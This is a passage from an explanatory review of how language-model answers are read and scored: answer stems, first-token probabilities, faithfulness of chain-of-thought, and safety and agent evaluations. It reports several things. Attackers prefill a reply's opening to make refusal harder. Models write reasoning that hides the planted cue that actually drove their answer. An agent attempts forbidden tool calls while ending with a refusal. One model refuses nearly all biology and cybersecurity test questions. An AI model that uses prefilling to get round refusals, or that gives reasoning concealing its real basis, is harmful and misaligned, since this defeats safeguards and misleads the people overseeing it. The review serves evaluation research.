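Without solved examples in the prompt, chat models often start their answers with something other than an option letter. Cappelletti and colleagues call it misalignment when the most probable first token is not an option, as in "I believe the answer is A", and misinterpretation when the token matches an option but is an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C". Their answer stem is meant to fix both problems. They tested it on eight models and 14 multiple-choice tests, with the default wording "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:".

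The table shows commitment rates and first-token accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Commitment, no stem | Commitment, stem | Accuracy, no stem | Accuracy, stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B would have started its reply with something other than an answer letter on nine questions in ten, yet its forced reads were right 63.1% of the time. The stem raised their accuracy by only about 5 points. The reads were a poor guide to the model's replies but still reflected most of its knowledge of the subject.

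Other models gained much more. Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 33.9% to 72.1% on MMLU and by an average of 25.9 points across the tests. Adding "Please answer only with" and the list of options to the prompt helped less reliably. The stem could also lower a score. Gemma-7B's fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on a test of moral decisions.

The evidence on misinterpretation is less direct. Cappelletti and colleagues counted how many different tokens followed the opening letter, reasoning that a letter meant as a choice has a predictable continuation, such as a full stop. The number fell sharply when the stem was used, which suggests that fewer letters were ordinary words, but the researchers didn't check what each letter meant.

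### A forecast that answered another question

In Guo and colleagues' forecasting task, a model writes a note of up to 32 words about a passage, then answers a multiple-choice question from the note alone. The same model is also given the note and the question together and forecasts how many of a hundred readers with only the note would answer correctly. Qwen3-4B failed at the forecast because it answered the quoted question first, and Guo and colleagues looked for the cause.

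When the researchers deleted the quoted question's instruction to answer A, B, C or D, the three Qwen3 models stopped beginning their answers with a letter. Keeping the instruction but adding the stem "Out of 100 such readers, about" also prevented this. The stem raised the median option mass from below one half to above it in all nine models tested.

The researchers then checked the forecasts for 240 passages against whether the reader had answered correctly. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.250.

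| Model | AUC, no stem | AUC, stem | Brier, no stem | Brier, stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.628 | 0.449 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.486 | 0.644 | 0.535 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.496 | 0.574 | 0.441 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3 average | 0.493 | 0.615 | 0.475 | 0.254 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.523 | 0.604 | 0.264 | 0.252 |

The Qwen3 models gained an average of 0.122 in AUC (95% interval 0.045 to 0.199), though the gain for Qwen3-14B alone could be due to chance. With the stem, the forecasts ranked passages better than guessing, but they were still poor as probabilities because their average Brier score was slightly worse than the score from always forecasting 50%.

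The models' written forecasts ranked the passages worse than the stemmed probabilities did. When Guo and colleagues took the number from the unrestricted reply, the average AUC over the four models was 0.077 lower. Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages, so its written forecasts barely distinguished them. A written number records only the model's top choice, while the probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were.

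### Why renormalising hides the fault

The forecast is a weighted average of the five numbers:

forecast = (0.1 × p(10) + 0.3 × p(30) + 0.5 × p(50) + 0.7 × p(70) + 0.9 × p(90)) / (p(10) + p(30) + p(50) + p(70) + p(90))

Suppose the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, and the forecast is 0.60. If every probability were a trillion times smaller, the forecast would still be 0.60, because the calculation divides by the option mass, which is the sum of these probabilities. An evaluator who saves only the forecast therefore can't tell whether the model was about to write a number.

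The true-or-false scores described earlier were useful despite a low option mass, but only after renormalising. Guo and colleagues took the test from lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating a model's uncertainty, and the library's version uses the raw probability of "True". For the three Qwen3 models, that raw probability predicted correct answers with an average AUC of 0.503 on MMLU and 0.473 on trivia. Renormalising "True" against "False" raised these averages to the 0.660 and 0.860 reported earlier.

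The raw score failed because it mixes two quantities:

log p(True) = log(option mass) + log(share of the option mass on "True")

On MMLU, the share alone gave Qwen3-4B an AUC of 0.674. Combining it with option mass lowered the AUC to 0.423, worse than guessing, because option mass tended to be smaller when the model's answer was correct. Renormalising removed that misleading part, but in the forecasting task it left nothing useful. Option mass was tiny in both cases, so a tiny option mass is a warning that the evaluator has to compare the score with known outcomes.

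Scoring software often uses the design that caused the trouble, in which a prompt quotes one question while asking another. Guo and colleagues found that lm-polygraph enables its true-or-false method in 23 of the 30 configurations it ships with. AlpacaEval, which uses judge models to compare replies, reads probabilities over a fixed set of answers in 12 of its 44 judge configurations. At least 14 of the 805 instructions it quotes require a fixed answer format of their own. But in lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program, none of the 8,412 tasks that score a fixed set of answers has this design.

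Reading the judge's text does not avoid the problem. In OpenCompass, another testing program, 27 of 131 judge configurations quote a lettered question and take the first capital A or B in the judge's written reply as the verdict, where A means correct and B means incorrect. If the judge answers the quoted question instead of grading the candidate answer, the program can mistake its letter for a verdict. The researchers tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 500 pairs of questions and candidate answers. The judge made 44 errors when the right option's letter matched the letter for the wrong verdict, and one error when the researchers reordered the options so that the right one was C or D.

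### Spaces and shared tokens

An evaluator may also score the wrong version of the answer token. After a prompt that ends with "Answer:", software can score either the letter alone or a token that combines a space and the letter. *Mind the Gap* compared the two on 15 models. On MMLU, the combined token gave higher accuracy for every model, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points. This moved first place from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. The 11-point difference mentioned earlier was for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues.

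The combined token also brought confidence closer to accuracy for most models. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering, the choice of token no longer significantly affected its accuracy (69.6% against 70.1%). Even well-known studies have used different tokens, with the original MMLU paper scoring the combined token and the Santurkar survey study scoring the bare letter.

Guo and colleagues found two related problems with spaces. The chat templates of Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B leave out the space before the reply, so the model's next token may be a space. Adding that space made a permitted number the most likely next token on 63 of 64 items for Falcon. Adding the space to the options instead can make things worse. On a published prompt that rates summaries from 1 to 5, this raised Qwen3-4B's option mass from about 0.00001 to 0.994. But all five options now began with the same space token,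 so 0.994 was only the probability of a space and gave no information about which rating the model favored.

They recommend checking the option mass, the most probable token and the model's unrestricted reply, and confirming that the options start with different tokens in the actual prompt. An evaluator who adds a stem has to repeat these checks, because the stem moves the scored position.

### Does a stem measure an answer or create one?

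A model's finished answers come from all the ways its reply might begin:

p(finished answer is *a*) = sum over openings of p(opening) × p(finished answer is *a* | opening)

A stem replaces this sum with a single opening that the evaluator chose, which the model might rarely write itself. If the model would give the same answer after any opening, the stem measures that answer with little compute. Otherwise, the stem partly determines the answer.

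Some evidence suggests that scores taken with a stem are stable. When Guo and colleagues replaced their stem with the single word "Number:", the average AUC for the Qwen3 models hardly changed (0.615 against 0.616). Cappelletti and colleagues found that stemmed scoring was often at least as accurate as using other models to extract answers from free replies. However, the comparison by Lyu and colleagues showed that methods with similar accuracy can still give different answers.

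The choice of repair can change the forecasts even when each repaired prompt produces a number at the scored position. Deleting the quoted instruction gave the Qwen3 models a median option mass above 0.9998, so the next token was typically almost certain to be a number. But the forecasts ranked passages less well than with the stem, with an AUC 0.049 lower on average across the four models.

The difference matters most for refusals. In the worked example at the start, the model declined to answer in 30% of replies. A stem that ends just before a letter leaves the model little room to decline, so letter scoring records a choice every time. Attackers write the opening of a model's reply for the same reason, to make refusal harder. Jones and colleagues note that one of their measures, the probability of a dangerous keyword partway through a sentence, applies only if an attacker can write the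 start of the reply. A stemmed score in a safety test likewise estimates what such an attacker could obtain, and may overstate what an ordinary user would see. Evaluators can measure the gap by collecting ordinary replies to some of the same questions and comparing them item by item, counting refusals separately.

### Who can still read the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every token's probability and write any stem. The leading closed models offer much less, and access has changed with each generation. Hu and Levy left ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of their paper because those models gave no token probabilities. OpenAI then removed some access to GPT-3.5's probabilities two days before a conference accepted the paper.

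Users on OpenAI's forum describe uneven access to token probabilities in the GPT-5 series. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, no OpenAI reasoning model had returned them since o1-preview. Later models returned some when users turned reasoning off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that GPT-5.4 returned the 20 most probable tokens at each position, while the same request to GPT-5.4-mini failed. Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the probabilities came back empty when the request also required a fixed output format, which is when they would be useful for classification.

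Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling, in which a request includes the start of the model's reply, from its newer models. Its older guide, *Prefill Claude's response*, recommended prefilling to skip preambles and control the format when extended thinking was off. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software company Agno. Anthropic's *Migration guide* confirms that Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 return an error if a request uses prefilling, and recommends putting instructions in the system prompt instead. Cappelletti and colleagues found that instructions are less reliable than a prefilled stem.

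According to a reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a forum thread started by the user Jiri_Podivin, token probabilities for Google's Gemini were not available through its OpenAI-compatible interface. Google's own interface may differ.

Reasoning models make the probabilities harder to interpret, even when they are available. Turning reasoning off to get them tests the model in a different mode from the one many people use, and Anthropic does not let users turn it off in Fable 5.1. Leaving it on can make the first token meaningless as an answer. When Guo and colleagues ran lm-polygraph on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with reasoning on, the library stopped every answer after the marker that opens the reasoning and a line break, then scored the marker as if it were the answer. This happened on all 500 questions in each test.

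## The case that the early answer is the decision and the rest is justification

When a model opens its reply with "No", that word becomes part of the text it has to continue, and the explanation that follows usually agrees with it. According to a third view of the disagreement, which builds on this, a model often settles its answer at or before the first token and then writes support for it. If so, a long response makes the answer more persuasive without adding evidence that it is right.

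This view covers two patterns. In one, the model states its answer and then defends it, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. In the other, the model writes a chain of thought before giving an answer it would have given anyway. The reasoning then looks like the source of the answer, and only an experiment can show whether it was. A first-token score can capture an answer that the model states at once. When the reply opens with reasoning, an answer stem is needed to capture the answer the model would already give.

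### Answers stated first and then defended

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (the answer was always yes)
- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (always no)
- whether a list of 12 flights among 14 cities allows a trip from one given city to another (always no)

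The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. Many of these answers were wrong, and the models always went on to justify the wrong ones. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745.

In a new conversation, the researchers then asked each model about the false claims from its wrong replies. GPT-4 now correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Zhang and colleagues use the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where one hallucination leads the model to add further false statements consistent with it.

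| Questions | Model | Wrong, answer first | False claims recognised | Wrong, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | ChatGPT | 67.8% | 36.9% | 0.4% |
| Primes | GPT-4 | 74.8% | 92.5% | 7.4% |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 30.6% | 64.1% | 0% |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 87.0% | 74.3% | 0% |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 82.0% | 96.6% | 27.8% |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 4.2% |

(The paper prints 68.6% for ChatGPT's recognition rate on senators, but its count of 98 out of 153 gives 64.1%.)

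For the last column, the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to each question. GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9%. But snowballing still occurred within the reasoning. In 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, the model had written a claim that it could separately recognise as false.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the early errors to the limited computation a model can do before producing one token. Theoretical results suggest that testing whether a large number is prime or tracing a route through a large network takes more steps than this limit allows, so the first token has to be partly a guess.

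The study is better evidence of how models justify wrong answers than of how often they give them. All the questions in a set had the same answer, so a model biased towards "No" on primes would get nearly all of them wrong. The same bias could inflate the rate at which models appeared to recognize their errors, because "no" was also the right reply when the researchers asked whether a false factor divided a prime.

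*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) reused the three question sets to test 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier. When models got a senator's education wrong, the correct information was often in the training data, which fits the idea that the errors are not simply gaps in knowledge.

Evidence from newer models comes from other tasks. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model was right in all 100 trials when a ten-line prompt told it to work through the situation, task, action and result. Jo also put these four steps into the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching product, which told the model to "Lead with specifics". With that prompt, the model was right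 in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash. Jo blames the pressure to give a conclusion first, but the long prompt also gave the model a different role and many other instructions.

Snowballing also occurs between the claims in long answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked successive factual claims by Qwen3 models. In the 8B model, 29% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about half of those that followed an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.71. For the 0.6B model the ratio was only 1.08. Hard topics could produce such runs of errors without snowballing, but the pattern remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers containing both kinds of claim. Adjusting the token probabilities between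 an unsupported claim and the next claim also prevented 21–60% of the second errors, which is stronger evidence that one error helps to cause another.

### Answers settled before the reasoning

The best-known evidence for silently settled answers is a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) says they reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always the same letter, such as B. When this pattern led models to a wrong answer, they still wrote detailed reasoning for it, but gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. According to Jo, accuracy fell by up to 36%.

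Newer models make similar omissions. When researchers planted an answer in the prompt in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. A model that doesn't mention the hint also may not have settled on its answer in advance. The hint could affect each step of the reasoning as the model writes it, and the reasoning would still help produce the answer.

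In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether the answer depends on the reasoning. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight multiple-choice tests and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. They cut each chain short at every possible point, including before the first sentence, and made the model answer from what was left. In a separate experiment, they used another model to put a mistake into one sentence and let the original model continue from there. In both experiments, they added an answer stem and compared the probabilities of the answer letters.

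If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is missing or wrong, the reasoning was probably post hoc. The table gives results for five of the tests. A sensitivity of 0 means the answer never changed, and higher values mean it changed more often.

| Test | Sensitivity to cutting | Sensitivity to mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
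| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three easiest tests. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that larger models can often answer confidently without reasoning.

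An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence of rationalisation, because a model that already knows the answer will give it with or without reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same mostly on questions where the model's initial belief was strong, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where that belief was weak. Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. And if reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, it hardly matters whether an evaluator records the opening answer or the finished one. The choice matters on tests like AQuA, where the early answers were much less accurate.

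Newer models vary widely on tests of this kind. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), planting a mistake greatly reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy but hardly affected three Claude models. Researchers can often predict an answer from a model's internal activations before the reasoning starts, and *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports changing answers by altering those activations. But in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the agents' decisions typically settled only about halfway through the reasoning.

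Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unstated decisions without planting cues or editing the reasoning. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, and sampled ten replies to each question. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly answered "No" to both questions about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Its reasoning for one question was a comparison of hemispheres, and its reasoning for the other was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

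The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general leaning towards "Yes" or "No" on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.14% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had 0.04%. The researchers think the models were mostly rationalising an existing leaning, but they could not rule out that the wording changed which facts the models recalled, in which case the reasoning would have led to the answer.

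In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B the car-wash question with five system prompts, each with thinking mode on and off. The model recommended walking in 85–100% of sampled replies in every combination. Jo interprets this as an answer that comes before the reasoning and isn't changed by it. However, in the reply Jo describes in detail, the model treated the question as a choice about speed, weather and effort and never established where the car was, so that reasoning could have produced the wrong answer by itself.

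False claims can lead a model to a wrong answer. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) asked models whether they could colour a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. Some models invented connections and then wrongly concluded that no colouring existed. In one set of 39 such replies from DeepSeek-R1, 33 would have been right if the connections had been real. The same was true of 17 of 143 replies in a set from Grok 3 Mini, so invented connections do not explain every error of this kind.

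The most direct sign that an early answer is fixed is that the model reasons its way to a better one but doesn't use it. In *TuringSpace* (2026), a test built on the interactive puzzles that websites use to screen out bots, a model worked out where a falling block would land, stated that cell as its conclusion, and then submitted the cell it had chosen at the start. This case comes from an analysis of failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often reasoning corrects an early mistake.

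### Does defending an answer make it the model's judgement?

The argument for relying on the early answer is that the model settles on it first and then writes text to agree with it, right or wrong. If so, the later text is not independent evidence of what the model decided, though a reader can still check it for evidence of whether the answer is correct. For example, GPT-4 argued that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that argument fails because 13 × 745 is 9,685.

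There is good evidence that models stand by what they have already written. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own mistake / accuracy after the user's mistake)

A blind spot of 0% means the model corrects its own mistakes as well as it corrects the same mistakes from another source, and 100% means it never corrects its own. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning training, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct themselves but did not. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found a related bias, in which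 a model tended to keep an earlier answer when the prompt presented it as the model's own, but not when the prompt attributed it to another model.

If a model defends its early answer because it has already written it, the defence is not evidence that the answer was its best judgement, so the argument may fail. In the snowballing study, GPT-4's opening answers were wrong 83.4% of the time, although the model could work out most of the answers when it reasoned first.

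A model may defend an answer that came from a random draw. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asked Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run contained the same text up to that point, so neither model could have made a different choice in each run. When Shkolnikov later asked for the choice, the answers were spread over the ten options. Once a sampled answer was in the conversation, the models kept to it about 99% of the time, and their explanations matched it. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating such a later report as evidence of an earlier choice.

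Sampling can also produce an opening that the model rates as less likely than another. Shkolnikov gave the models a record and asked a factual question about it. When the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false, even though the model gave the true one a higher probability. A first-token score avoids this error because it involves no sampling.

Models may learn in training to stand by an early answer. Tsui found that ordinary instruction-tuning data seldom contains words such as "Wait" that mark a correction, while data for training reasoning models contains many. Retraining Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so they are more likely to correct an early mistake in the text that follows it.

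Snowballing may also explain fewer everyday errors than the 2023 figures suggest. When Tsui showed models their own natural mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. Much of the difference may be because Zhang and colleagues chose questions on which a wrong answer would need a false claim that was easy to check.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes how DiffusionGemma can revise its opening, because it fills in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. On a mathematics question with an instruction to answer first, its leading answer was 9 until it worked through the reasoning further down, and then it changed the opening to 8. A left-to-right model that had written 9 would have had to defend or retract it later in the reply.

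## The case that the right reading depends on what the score is for

A fourth view, unlike the previous three, is that no single reading represents a model's behaviour, because first-token scores, opening verdicts and finished answers measure different things. On this view, the reading that counts is the one that reaches a person or triggers an action.

The argument comes from measurement theory. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety test, explains that a score loses construct validity when it no longer tracks its construct, the attribute it should measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found weaknesses in tasks and scoring that undermined the claims based on them. On this view, evaluators should say what the score is meant to measure before asking whether the first token or the finished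 text is "the" answer.

Even outside safety testing, probabilities and generated text can rank models differently without either being wrong. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) scored models on the probability they assigned to a human-written reply and on how closely their own replies resembled it. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B differed more than any other pair of small models on the probability measure, but were indistinguishable on the resemblance measures. A developer choosing a model to write replies would care more about resemblance.

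The table lists seven uses of a model or a score, with the reading that fits each.

| Use | Fitting reading |
|---|---|
| A person reads a whole reply | The finished text |
| A person reads a reply as it streams | All the text displayed, even if the system later withdraws it |
| Software takes only the first field | The value in that field |
| An agent acts by calling a tool | The tool call |
| A test of hazardous knowledge | Whichever reading gets the most correct answers, with refusals counted separately |
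| A test of willingness to help with harm | Ordinary finished replies, sampled several times |
| A judge model grades other models | The verdict that the scoring software records |

### Replies that people read

A person can act on any part of a reply, so the evaluator has to grade all of it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a request for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge. GPT-5 opened with "Sorry" and withheld the figures, but recommended safety standards and offered a checklist for suppliers. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes what it calls partial compliance, where a reply sounds cooperative and contains no refusal but leaves out the details a person would need to act. A score based on the opening would record GPT-5's reply as a bare refusal and a partially compliant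 reply as full compliance.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a safety grade by a helpfulness grade, both based on the final response. A clearly unsafe reply gets no reward, however it opens, and a refusal gets more if it includes safe help. This encourages replies that decline and then assist, which makes an opening "Sorry" less predictive of what follows. In OpenAI's disallowed-content tests of GPT-5.6, the primary metric is also based on whether the output contains such content. OpenAI runs these tests without system-level safeguards, so they measure the model's behavior rather than what reaches users of a filtered product.

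Order matters when a reply is streamed, because the user sees each piece of text as the model produces it, and a later apology or deletion can't undo what they have already read. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) points out that a system that checks only completed replies must either delay them or risk showing harmful text before withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses*, the moderation scores that developers can request with a reply arrive only after the full output is available.

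Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, tested a filter on 813 unsafe responses in which annotators had marked where the unsafe content began. In 91% of them, it began in the first sentence. The first token still isn't a good reading, because the marked sentences typically begin with neutral words. The filter instead estimates the risk of each partial reply. To train it, the researchers sampled continuations from four models, had a safety classifier score each completed reply, and averaged the scores. A fragment such as "To build a bomb, first you must" therefore gets a high score before any instruction appears.

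The largest version of the filter raised an alarm by the end of the marked sentence in 92.6% of responses. Even in those responses, a user may have read most of the sentence before the alarm. An evaluator measuring exposure should therefore count both the alarms and the harmful text displayed before them.

### Outputs that software acts on

Many applications ask a model to fill in named fields, such as "decision" and "explanation", but use only one of them. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, another guide for developers, explains that the model produces the fields in the order the developer lists them and that software can process them before the response is complete. If an application approves a request as soon as "decision" arrives, an explanation that supports the opposite decision arrives too late to prevent the approval.

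A first-token score can be exactly right when an application restricts the model's answer. Suppose a field allows only "approve" or "reject", and the software blocks every other token. The application is then making a forced read, so the evaluator should make the same one, with the same prompt and fields. Refusals still need separate treatment because OpenAI returns them in a separate field, which a carelessly written application might ignore.

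Free-text testing could give a badly wrong estimate of a model's accuracy in an application that accepts only an answer. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested models on 100 hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o solved 56.3% when it could reason freely, 17.0% when it could return only an answer field, and 58.7% when the format also had a reasoning field. The free-text score would have overstated its answer-only accuracy by 39 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same with free reasoning (92.3%) and an answer-only format (91.7%), so the size of the error depends on the model.

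A valid format also doesn't show whether the choice is safe. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) studied models that place orders and found that enforcing the format lowered Qwen3-30B's rate of unsafe acceptances only from 15.0% to 14.3%. It recommends a separate check before any transaction goes through.

An agent, which is a model that can use tools such as databases and payment systems, acts through its tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP* (unrelated to the similarly titled paper on spaces before answer letters), gave six models requests that they should have refused and recorded both their tool calls and their final messages. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal that revealed no personal data, but it had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. The model may have changed course late in some of these runs, since the researchers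 graded the message written after all the calls, but refusing late doesn't retrieve data that an agent has already sent.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same disagreement between refusals and tool calls in open-weight models. Training on 80 written refusals reduced harmful calls in some of them, but Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools even for harmless requests.

A low rate of unsafe calls may also mean only that a model seldom uses tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that Command R 7B called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. An evaluator should therefore also report how often the model calls tools.

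### Knowledge, willingness and judging

A test of hazardous knowledge is meant to measure what a model could tell someone who got past its refusals. On such a test, a refusal is missing data, and counting it as a wrong answer makes the model look ignorant. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. Vals AI published one set of scores that counted refusals as failures and another that included answers from Claude Opus 4.8, which took over when Fable 5 refused. Neither set measures what Fable 5 knows about those subjects.

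Letter probabilities or an answer stem can recover some of the dangerous knowledge a model withholds when it refuses to answer. They can also understate that knowledge when a question requires reasoning, so the evaluator should also test the model with written reasoning and use the higher accuracy. Underestimating dangerous knowledge is usually worse than overestimating it. An outsider testing Fable 5 can't add a stem and would need the developer to supply a version that doesn't refuse.

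A test of willingness measures whether the model will help someone who simply makes a harmful request. A refusal counts as a result, so an answer stem would interfere with the test. The evaluator should use ordinary prompts, sample several replies and grade what they contain. Gupta and colleagues did this for their chat prompts, counting a reply as compliance if it gave a disclaimer and then helped.

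For a judge model, the verdict that matters is the one that enters the results. If the scoring software takes the first letter, it records X for a judge that opens with X but concludes Y after reasoning. The evaluator may want to change that software, but an audit of existing results has to use the verdicts it recorded.

Other pipelines average a judge's possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports two runs of the same query in which ChatGPT wrote a grade of 3. In one run, grades 3 and 4 had probabilities of 90% and 10%, which gives a mean of 3.10. In the other they had 82% and 18%, which gives 3.18. The weighted mean can separate papers with the same written grade, but a gap of 0.08 could be noise, since here the input was identical.

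### One thousand responses to harmful requests

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator collects 1,000 responses to harmful requests. Of these, 900 open by refusing, but 30 of those go on to give harmful content. The other 100 open by complying, but 60 of them stop before giving anything usable.

| Opening | Harmful content | No harmful content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 30 | 870 | 900 |
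| Complies | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Reading only the opening flags 100 responses (10%), and reading the whole text flags 70 (7%). The rates are similar, but only 40 responses appear in both groups. Reading only the opening misses 30 of the 70 harmful responses, and 60 of the 100 it flags are harmless.

The overall agreement of 91% is also misleading, because most responses are plain refusals that any method would classify correctly. Cohen's kappa is only 0.42 out of 1. You can't tell any of this from the totals alone, because the 100 responses that open by complying could include all 70 harmful responses or none of them.

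Cartagena and Teixeira raise the same problem with separate rates for refusal and harm in agent tests. They suggest that a model with a 60% refusal rate and an 80% harm rate might almost never refuse and cause harm in the same run. But if both rates are shares of the same runs, at least 40% of runs must contain both, because the rates add up to 140%. The overlap could still be anywhere from 40% to 60%, so their recommendation to measure it directly holds.

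All 70 harmful responses count for the person reading them. Working instructions are just as usable after "I can't help with that" as they are after "Sure". If the developer retrained the model so that 20 of the 40 harmful responses that opened by complying opened with a refusal instead, and nothing else changed, the opening score would improve from 10% to 8%, but users would receive the same harmful content.

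The 60 responses that open by complying and then stop are less serious, but an evaluator may still want to record them. If a length limit cut them off, a user could ask the model to continue. If they are partial compliance, they may be the safe result the developer wanted. Zheng and colleagues found that models seldom used partial compliance on their own, so a real test might contain fewer such replies than this example.

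### Objections to using several readings

Critics can object that allowing several readings lets a developer publish the most flattering one. In the example, a developer could report 10%, 7%, or the 4% that both readings flag. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) compared first-token probabilities with generated answers on the same items. The two measures agreed in direction in all six comparisons of content but diverged in four of the six comparisons of location, so a researcher could have reported whichever result was more convenient.

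Naming the primary reading before the test removes much of this freedom. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that researchers state the intended interpretation, the procedure and the decision the score will inform before they treat a difference in scores as evidence. For a chat product, the evaluator in the example would choose the finished text as the primary reading beforehand, report 7%, and publish the full table alongside it.

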